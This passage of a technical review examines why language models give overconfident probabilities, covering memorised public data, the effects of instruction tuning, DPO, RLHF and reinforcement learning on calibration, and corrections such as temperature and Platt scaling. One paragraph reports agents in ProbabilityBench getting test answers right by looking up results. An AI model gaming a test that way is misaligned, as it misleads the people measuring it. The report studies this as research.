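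The coin and server experiments therefore show polarised behaviour without showing that a model is wrong about the world. The marble test is similarly ambiguous, because a model continuing a story has to choose some colour. Income scores based on answer letters also partly reflect a choice of answer. Stated numbers are better evidence of what a model represents as likely, so the tuned Llama 3 70B's ECE of 0.25 on stated numbers is stronger evidence that a model misjudges probabilities than GPT-4o's 99.7% for a red marble.

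### What models can memorise from public data

Census records and most of the datasets in Ren and colleagues' study are public, so models may have seen some of the outcomes. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), researchers removed every example of one category from a dataset and asked a language model to classify the removed rows. Eight conventional methods scored zero because they had never seen the category. The language model recovered the original labels almost perfectly for a breast cancer dataset and a well-known iris flower dataset, so it must have recognised the data.

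GPT-4o's lowest ECE in Ren and colleagues' study was 0.036, also on a breast cancer dataset. Memorised labels could help explain this, although the task was fairly easy, since even the small Mistral 7B had an AUC of 0.96. If memorisation did contribute, it made GPT-4o look better calibrated, as leaked answers usually do.

Tests for memorisation can miss such cases. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that models reproduced almost none of Adult, a popular income dataset, in tests of exact recall, although other tests indicated that they had seen it. Cruz and colleagues modelled their income task on Adult but used newer records. Ren and colleagues argue that their models had not memorised whole rows, because the models predicted some columns much better than others. The models could still have memorised particular columns.

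Bordt and Nori (2024) observed in *Elephants Never Forget* that models can also learn the statistics of a dataset without memorising its rows. A related paper by Bordt (2024), also titled *Elephants Never Forget*, found that models did better on datasets they had seen in training but still made useful predictions on new ones.

Memorised statistics are an unlikely cause of polarised scores. Memorising that about 37% of workers earn above $50,000 would tend to move a model's scores towards moderate probabilities. Memorised individual records would make the scores extreme but also correct, whereas the tuned Llama 3 70B had about 91% confidence and 69% accuracy.

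Statistics a model has read could, however, make its probabilities look better than its judgement of individuals. On the question of whether people had moved house, the tuned Llama 3 70B had an ECE of only 0.05, but its AUC was 0.52, close to guessing. The conventional model reached an AUC of 0.74, so the facts contained useful information. A model can have a low ECE and an AUC near 0.5 if it gives nearly everyone a probability close to the national average, which it may have read.

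### Invented worlds with exact probabilities

Another limit of real data is that each person has only one recorded outcome, so researchers never see an individual's true probability. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using three simulated worlds: peer review, company defaults and AI agents that may be leaking secrets. Each test case is a short memo that leaves out some of the information that determines the outcome. Because the researchers wrote the rules of each world, they can calculate the exact probability given what the memo reveals. In one example, a healthcare company has a 12.3% chance of default.

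The models see example memos with their outcomes, but not the rules or the probabilities. Dai and colleagues then compare the true probability p\* with the model's probability q, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = p\* ln(p\* / q) + (1 − p\*) ln((1 − p\*) / (1 − q))

This is the expected log loss that the model could have avoided, and it is zero only when q equals p\*. For the healthcare company, a forecast of 20% gives a divergence of about 0.02, while a forecast of 1% gives about 0.20. The second forecast is much worse even though the company will probably not default.

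Scoring answers against exact probabilities also helps detect memorised outcomes. If this company defaulted in the simulation, an agent that had looked up the result would answer "yes" and be marked correct on an ordinary test, but its expected accuracy against the true probability would be only 12.3%. Dai and colleagues found that agents could get every test answer right by looking up the results, but their accuracy against the true probabilities was below the best achievable from the memos.

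The study tested 16 recent models, half of them ordinary generative models and half "decision models", a type that includes Jev and Perplexity Decider. With 25 example memos per case, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two. The models could not have recalled population statistics, because the worlds were invented. But the rankings alone don't show whether the remaining errors come from overconfidence, because KL divergence does not distinguish forecasts that are too extreme from those that are too cautious.

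## Which stage of training makes the probabilities extreme?

A base model and its instruction-tuned version share the same pretraining data, including any leaked test questions. If the tuned version is much more overconfident, tuning must have contributed to the difference. Cruz and colleagues found that the tuned version was much more overconfident in several pairs of models on their census questions. Other researchers have since compared models at individual stages of training.

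### The argument from paired models

Suppose a base model has a mean confidence of 62% and an accuracy of 60%, and its tuned version has a mean confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 65%. The overconfidence gap grows from 2 points to 20, so 18 points appeared during tuning. This calculation doesn't require private questions or a way to detect leaks.

The tuning data may also contain questions similar to those in the test. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared base and tuned models on 22,267 trivia questions and also tuned some models themselves. Only one of the trivia questions overlapped with their 3,000 tuning examples. That check does not cover reworded questions or the much larger datasets used to tune the models they downloaded.

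*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reduces this problem by training a small Qwen3 model in different ways on the same questions and right answers. Training it to predict the right answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while training it on pairs of better and worse answers made calibration worse. Leaked answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference. However, the second method also needed worse answers, which were empty replies for two of the question sets.

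Memorisation and tuning can also work together. Suppose a memorised phrase gives a wrong answer a logit 1 higher than the right one's, so that the base model assigns the wrong answer 73%. If tuning multiplies all logit differences by 2.5, that probability rises to 92%. Tuning made the probability extreme, but the model might not have made the error without the memorised phrase.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

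Base models learn by minimising log loss. If a share π of the answers to which a model assigns probability p are right, the average loss on those answers and its slope are:

L(p) = −π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p)

dL/dp = (p − π) / (p(1 − p))

The slope of the loss is zero only when p equals π. If 60% of the answers are right, the loss is 0.673 at p = 0.6, 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 1.85 at p = 0.99. Training therefore pushes the probability towards the true frequency, and in this example it penalises near-certainty heavily.

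*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the same reasoning to whole responses. If multiplying all probabilities above some threshold by a common factor would reduce the loss, training has not reached a minimum. A well-trained base model should therefore be calibrated at that threshold, which is a weaker condition than a low expected calibration error (ECE). Even a model calibrated in this way should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once.

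### Early evidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models questions with lettered options and measured the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration generally improved with size and with example questions in the prompt.

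This result depended on the question format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. On true-or-false questions, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident, so some overconfidence at the extremes existed before any tuning.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The resulting models looked very badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that division turns a probability of 99.3% into 88%. Since the same constant worked on all three tests, RLHF seems to have scaled up the logits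 by a similar amount on each.

Calibration plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning generally worsened calibration. Calibration worsened more with more training steps and when the dataset contained many similar instructions, whereas longer pretraining on varied text improved it. The effect of extra steps resembles the way repeated training on the same items can make a model more certain about other items.

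### Calibration about meaning

The early studies mostly used single-token answers. Nakkiran and colleagues asked when base models are also calibrated about the meaning of free-form answers, measuring confidence by how often sampled answers share a meaning. To make "Paris" less likely in all its wordings, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first word onwards. It therefore needs to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris".

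Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated about meaning exactly when no simple adjustment of its confidence in its most frequent answer would reduce the log loss. They also conjecture, with partial proofs, that pretraining finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn. This conjecture predicts good calibration for base models that answer in a word or a sentence, but not for models that reason first, whose answers can't be predicted until they have worked through the problem, or for models trained with reinforcement learning.

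More than 650 experiments tested these predictions on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 responses per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under 1 billion parameters. When they reasoned before answering mathematics problems, they were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the responses. Many of the tuned models were badly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

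To test the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to base models to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated.

### Tuning or the chat format?

Tuned models usually receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, so an ordinary comparison with a base model changes both the training and the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two effects by also testing tuned models without the chat format. The table gives the ECE of the token probabilities on MMLU, the public multiple-choice test.

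| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning accounts for about five-sixths of the average increase, and the chat format accounts for the rest. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and by another 1.1 points with the chat format, so the models became more accurate but worse calibrated.

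Stated confidence was poorly calibrated even before tuning. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options as the answer and asked for a percentage confidence, the base models had an average ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the tuned models in the chat format. Log loss rewards a base model for predicting which number would come next in a text, and that number need not match the model's own chance of being right.

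Huang and colleagues found that the chat format had a larger effect. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. For Mistral 7B, these rose from 0.28% of questions in the base model to 3.88% after tuning and 7.32% with the chat format as well. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.08%, 0.48% and 2.86%.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to tuning, but in their figures tuning without the chat format accounts for about half of the increase in Mistral, a third in Qwen3 8B and a seventh in Llama. The comparison is also uneven because the base models' prompt included two example questions with answers, while the tuned models' prompt without the chat format did not.

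### More confidence in the assistant's answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a tuned model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. On MMLU, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn by all three measures:

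- 16 points when measured by the token probability of "true"
- 18 points when the models stated a percentage
- 27 points when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted into numbers

These figures are averages over the six models. The increase in stated percentages was under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

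Memorised data are a poor explanation for this difference, because the question and answer were identical in both conditions. The difference is also the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would produce. But the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. The percentage question also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer". On three question sets without listed options, the average increases were smaller, between 8 and 20 points.

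One simple proposed remedy is to put the model's answer in a user message before asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on the measure. Some of that improvement may come from lower confidence in general, since three of every four inserted answers were wrong. The models also remained inconsistent. Their confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 135% to 243% with the answers in the user's message, compared with 198% to 315% with them in the assistant's turn.

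### One model at four stages

Tuning usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict example replies, still using log loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. Some developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is right.

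Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built from it. Each version was saved after a different stage of training. The first two columns show the share of all questions that got near-certain answers, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | Near-certain and right (%) | Near-certain and wrong (%) | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong (%) |
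|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8 |
| DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 12 |
| RLVR | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13 |

Every stage made the probabilities more extreme, and right answers account for most of the increase. But the share of near-certain answers that were wrong tripled, so the added certainty was not fully justified. A share of 13% is less alarming than it may look, because the threshold applies to the average probability per token. A three-token answer that averages 0.95 per token has an overall probability of only 0.86.

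Most of the added near-certain errors came from DPO and RLVR, although the error rate among near-certain answers rose most during supervised fine-tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues found less harm from supervised fine-tuning. In their comparison of three related Mistral models, the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were both better calibrated than the DPO version. They measured confidence by how often a model gave an answer across repeated samples, which may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues also tested related Mistral models, but the token probabilities are hard to compare because average reply length varied from about 3 tokens to more than 29.

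Across five other pairs of base and tuned models, near-certain errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. The exact multiples are unreliable because the paper's figures conflict. In one set of results, tuning lowers Mistral 7B's accuracy from 52% to 42%, but in another it raises accuracy on both question sets. The number of near-certain errors for the same model also varies between tables, but it always rises with tuning.

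The near-certain errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. When the researchers sampled more answers from the tuned models, 68% of these errors recurred as the same false answer, so checking how often a model repeats an answer would often fail to reveal them.

### Preference training

DPO lacks the feature of log loss that discourages extreme probabilities. For each pair of replies, its loss is:

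loss = −ln σ(β · Δ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Δ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and β is a constant. The loss is 0.127 when β · Δ is 2 and 0.007 when it is 5, and it keeps falling as Δ grows. Log loss on a single example also keeps falling as the example's probability approaches 1, but a large body of text contains similar passages that continue in different ways, which stops the probabilities from going to 1. Preference data, by contrast, often contain only one verdict for each pair.

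Huang and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training a tuned Mistral 7B on the same preference data. After eight passes, near-certain errors had risen from 1,615 to 2,409, compared with 1,559 when they capped how far the loss rewards a larger difference. After one pass, the cap had little effect, with 1,630 errors without it and 1,591 with it. Qwen3 8B showed no runaway growth. Unlimited growth in Δ may therefore matter mainly when developers reuse the same preference data many times.

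RLHF can add a different bias if the reward model rates confident replies higher. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to pairs of replies from a test for reward models. When the two replies were identical except for the confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the one with high confidence higher, even if the reply was bad. They also rated the worse of two different replies higher much more often when it had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score.

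It is less clear how much this preference affects the trained models. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, RLHF lowered the ECE of stated confidence in nine of twelve comparisons, possibly because accuracy usually rose. For Mistral 7B, RLHF raised ECE on five of six question sets when the model answered without reasoning first.

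Changing only the reward model gives a clearer test. Leng and colleagues asked for a confidence score in some of the training prompts and used either the original reward model or one retrained to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. With the original, when Llama answered directly, its stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUC between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six question sets). With the retrained reward model, ECE was lower on all six sets for both Llama and Mistral, falling from 0.22 to 0.12 for Llama on CommonsenseQA. A reward model's preferences can therefore change how much confidence a model states, but this does not show how much of the overconfidence in other models comes from those preferences.

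### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes hallucination to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper surveys use this grading.

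The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance p of being right satisfies:

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t) > 0

This simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The incentive to guess is real, but the paper's evidence for its role in training is a survey of tests, not an experiment that trains the same model under different grading rules. The argument also explains why a model answers instead of declining, which is different from overconfidence. A model could guess every time and still report a 10% chance of being right without losing points. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the broader argument that tuning harms calibration because developers optimise for accuracy and generally don't measure calibration.

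### Rewards for right answers

Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards creates a more direct pressure towards extreme probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the evidence supports the first with probability π. If a model gives the first answer in a share q of its runs, its expected reward is:

R(q) = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

If the first answer is correct with probability π = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.52 when the model gives that answer with probability q = 0.6, and 0.60 when q = 1. Expected reward is therefore highest when the model always gives the first answer, whereas log loss would favour giving it 60% of the time. The model would then give the first answer in 100% of samples and be correct in 60% of them.

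In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), models became more confident and more overconfident during this kind of training on mathematics. But the models tested already had an ECE above 0.3 before the training, so these rewards did not cause all of the miscalibration.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, starting from the same models. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models and examined the probability of the final answer token. They conclude that reinforcement learning could not improve calibration because the answer tokens in the responses it could reward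 already had probabilities near 1, as often happens after written reasoning.

### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for the source of overconfidence inside one tuned model, Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode switched off. They used 450 short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The model should be certain where the pencil is if the story rules out two boxes, but express doubt if it rules out only one. The story contains all the relevant facts, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

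In the 300 uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence and could use words such as "might", in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5. The last figure may be too high, because the model gave a score without first giving an answer, so a 5 could have meant that it was sure the story did not settle the question.

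The researchers then used a tool that breaks the network's activity into recurring patterns, called features. They found a small group of features that pushed the model towards words such as "might", but no comparable group for certainty. Suppressing 20 of the uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of doubt from 99% to 0%, whereas suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty had no effect on correct expressions of certainty. The model therefore seems to express certainty unless the uncertainty features are active enough to override that default.

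Strengthening the same uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentence task and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" task. It corrected only 1 of 241 in the scoring task, where the model gave the score 5 an average probability of 95%. Mazzaccara and colleagues did not test the base version of Qwen3-4B, so it is unclear whether tuning created this default or the model learned it from ordinary text, in which people mostly don't hedge.

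## Can the probabilities be corrected, and what does that show about the cause?

Researchers can often remove much of a model's overconfidence without retraining it, and the kind of correction that works gives some evidence about the cause. Some corrections change the question, such as by asking for a number instead of a letter or by presenting the model's answer as the user's. Others keep the answer and adjust only the model's confidence in it. If one adjustment works for all questions, the confidence was informative but on the wrong scale. If no adjustment separates right answers from wrong ones, the confidence did not contain that information.

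### Temperature scaling

The simplest adjustment is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) applied to calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers, then apply it to other questions. With two options, this amounts to dividing the log-odds:

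ln(q / (1 − q)) = (1/T) · ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6. Dividing by a temperature of 2 gives 2.3, a probability of 0.91, and dividing by 3.3 gives 1.4, a probability of 0.80. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

Changing the temperature also preserves the ranking of answers by confidence across questions with two options, but it can change the ranking when there are more options. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.60 on each of two four-option questions. At a temperature of 2, its confidence falls to 0.55 if one other option had the remaining 0.40, but to 0.41 if the other three shared it equally.

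Guo and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify images and documents. For one network that sorts images into 100 categories, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also tried a separate constant for each category, but the fitted constants were nearly equal, so a single scale factor accounted for most of the miscalibration.

Correcting a language model's probabilities can require a large temperature. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted one temperature to each of four open models used for content moderation, using half of the data, and tested it on the other half. The temperatures averaged between 5.7 and 8.1 and cut ECE by a factor of 3.5 to 6. At a temperature of 8.1, a token probability of 0.999 becomes 0.70.

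Even if temperature scaling corrects a model's overconfidence, memorisation could still be the cause. Guo and colleagues suggest that their networks were overconfident because they carried over certainty from training images they had already learned, and a single temperature largely corrected this. Temperature scaling could therefore work just as well on overconfidence carried over from memorised test questions as on overconfidence from human feedback, which Kadavath and colleagues largely removed with a temperature of 2.5.

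### Comparing the temperatures for public and private questions

Fitting a temperature separately to public and private questions would show whether a model's confidence changes when it has no memorised answers to use. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) used temperature scaling similarly, to remove differences in overall confidence that could hide other differences between models.

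For simplicity, suppose that a model answers a public and a private set of two-option questions, and is equally confident in all its answers within each set. It is 99% confident and 91% accurate on the public questions, and 93% confident and 78% accurate on the private ones. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to match its accuracy on both sets. The model was overconfident on both, but its rescaled confidence falls by the right amount from the public questions to the private ones.

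In the earlier example with 400 questions of each kind, the model was 95% confident and 85% accurate on the public questions, and 93% confident and 70% accurate on the private ones. Under the same assumptions, correcting the overconfidence takes a temperature of 1.7 for the public questions and 3.1 for the private ones. Applying the public temperature to the private questions lowers confidence only to 82%, which is still 12 points above accuracy. If the two sets are equally difficult, the model's confidence does not adjust properly for the lack of memorised answers. If the private questions are harder, the model may instead be failing to adjust its confidence for difficulty.

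No temperature can help a user find the errors if right and wrong answers receive the same confidence, because rescaling moves them together.

We don't have a comparison of models' confidence on matched public and private questions, so the closest evidence comes from corrections that researchers developed on one subject and tested on another.

### Judging scientific evidence

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested models on hypotheses from three fields of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants influence human traits. The models read up to 16 experimental results and stated the probability that a further experiment supported the hypothesis. Half the hypotheses were supported, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

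GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277, both worse than that constant forecast. Yet they ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because their probabilities of support were too low on average. A low probability of support means high confidence in "not supported", so underconfidence in this sense is different from too little confidence in an answer.

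The low probabilities may reflect reasonable expectations, because only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene tests in the source data were positive. The catalogue of genetic variants, in contrast, is mostly positive findings. Claude Opus 5 did best on the variants, with a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.34 for the drugs and 0.29 for the gene tests. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking.

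Temperature scaling cannot correct probabilities that are too low overall, because it treats both answers alike. Igoe and colleagues therefore used Platt scaling, which adds a constant:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here a scales the log-odds and b shifts them all up or down. The researchers fitted a and b on half of each field's hypotheses and applied them to the other half. The Brier scores fell to 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.200 for Claude Opus 5, while the AUCs hardly changed. These models could therefore rank stronger hypotheses above weaker ones, but the probabilities they stated were wrong.

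The models also overreacted to new evidence. Igoe and colleagues compared how far each result moved a model's log-odds with the shift that the outcomes justified. The changes were too large on average for both frontier models, and about eight times too large for an untrained Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning. Random variation between replies exaggerates these figures. Memorised answers are unlikely to be the cause, since the models were reacting to results they had just read.

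To see whether better calibration transfers, the researchers trained versions of Qwen3 on two of the fields, tested them on the third, and compared the gains with those of a version trained on all three. Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in reliability, the calibration component of the Brier score, carried over to the new field. Almost none of the improvement in resolution did (between −7% and 10%), so the models had learned to scale their probabilities better but not how to rank hypotheses in an unfamiliar field.

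This transfer may be easier than it would be in practice, because every field had the same 50% share of supported hypotheses and a model could carry over that fact alone. Platt scaling also requires known outcomes from the field where people will use it.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The model tries each problem several times. The target for the first confidence is the share of attempts that succeed, and the target for the second is 1 if that attempt's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 0.75 on all eight. The reward falls with the squared distance from each target, and the model also earns a reward for right answers.

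The training used 30,000 mathematics problems. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on new mathematics problems and three other question sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions). It compares the model before this training, after training that rewarded only right answers, and after CALIBER training. All figures use the confidence the model stated after its answer.

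| Questions | ECE before | ECE, right answers only | ECE, CALIBER | AUC before | AUC, right answers only | AUC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

After the model was trained only on right answers, its confidence on mathematics and GPQA no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so rescaling could not help identify the errors.

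CALIBER greatly reduced ECE on all four sets, but on GPQA the model's ability to rank its answers hardly changed. As in the biology study, better calibration carried over to a new subject without better ranking, although both improved on the two factual sets. The correction was also incomplete on SimpleQA, where the model got only 5% of the questions right, so the remaining ECE of 0.296 must be almost entirely overconfidence.

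Finlay and colleagues trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, to state its confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, nearly as good as CALIBER's 0.022, but its stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.51 compared with 0.80 for CALIBER. The model had apparently learned to state roughly its average accuracy every time.

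The change between the two confidence statements also indicates how much reasoning helps a model detect its own errors. On the three non-mathematical sets, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence moved slightly in the right direction from the first statement to the second, rising by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and falling by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found a larger benefit in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without special training. On mathematics, the AUC of their stated confidence rose from 0.61 before they solved a problem to 0.77 afterwards. On logic questions, however, the models ranked their answers better beforehand.

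### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

A model's internal activity may contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Kale trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. In five open models, the probes' expected calibration error on factual and logic questions was 0.17 to 0.20 lower than the stated confidence's. But a probe could do well by learning which topics a model is good at, without detecting individual errors.

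In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), who also developed LogProber, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers tested the models on topics left out of training. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models had stated before training. Part of that improvement may come from reading confidence with a probe instead of asking the models to state it.

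The models could have learned to predict accuracy itself or the consistency of their answers. Yax and colleagues define consistency as:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities over the options, a measure of how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy on the question is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

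When one Qwen3.5 model was tested on arithmetic problems that closely resembled its training problems, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When the same model was trained on medical questions and tested on unfamiliar medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also made predictions that matched consistency better than accuracy when tested on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, predictions tended to match accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

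Consistency is a useful guide when a model divides its probability among several options, but not when it reliably chooses the same wrong one. In the medical test, the Qwen3.5 model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which its accuracy was close to zero. Misplaced recall and repeated falsehoods could both produce such errors, because a model can learn a false association as strongly as a true one. Training of this kind may therefore teach a model to report its uncertainty without lowering its confidence in answers it consistently gets wrong.

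*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found the same problem with other methods. All four main types of error detection it tested did much worse on errors that a model makes consistently.

Yax and colleagues describe a model's ability to predict its accuracy on questions close to its training data as a kind of implicit contamination, because the model has learned how well it does on familiar questions. A model trained to predict its accuracy on half of a public test may therefore predict it well on the other half but still miss its errors elsewhere. The study tested small models that answered without reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

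### Corrections fitted on leaked questions

Leaked answers can make a correction too weak for clean items. In the earlier example, 40% of a public test had leaked. The model was 99% confident and 98% accurate on the leaked items, and 90% confident and 60% accurate on the clean ones. If every question has two options and confidence is uniform within each group, the temperature with the lowest log loss on the whole test is about 2.2. It lowers confidence to 89% on the leaked items, which is too low, and to 73% on the clean ones, which is still 13 points too high. Correcting the clean items would require a temperature of 5.4. If 80% of the test had leaked, the fitted temperature would be only 1.5, and confidence on the clean items would still be 21 points too high.

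*SCOPE* (2026) provides a close parallel with easy and hard questions. Its method asks a model which of two answers is better and accepts only judgements that pass a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate at or below 10%. When the researchers set the threshold on an easier test and applied it to a harder one, the error rate reached as much as 20%. When they set it on the harder test and applied it to the easier one, the error rate was between 3.5% and 6.7%, so the threshold rejected more judgements than necessary. A leaked test resembles the easier one, because the model gets more of it right than it would of new questions.

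A correction fitted on one test can also fail on another test of the same subject. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a correction based on token probabilities that worked well on data like those used to fit it. When the researchers fitted it on one mathematics dataset and applied it to another, it did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling only partly reduced a Mistral model's overconfidence on data unlike those used for calibration.

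Researchers sometimes try to make a correction fitted on public questions work on new ones by giving more weight to the public questions that most resemble the new ones. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this can work if the fitting data cover the new kinds of question and the same inputs lead to the same outcomes in both sets. Leakage breaks the second condition, because a model is more likely to be right on a leaked question than on an equally difficult new one about the same topic. Reweighting by topic or difficulty would not remove that difference, so the correction needs at least some questions that the model has not seen.
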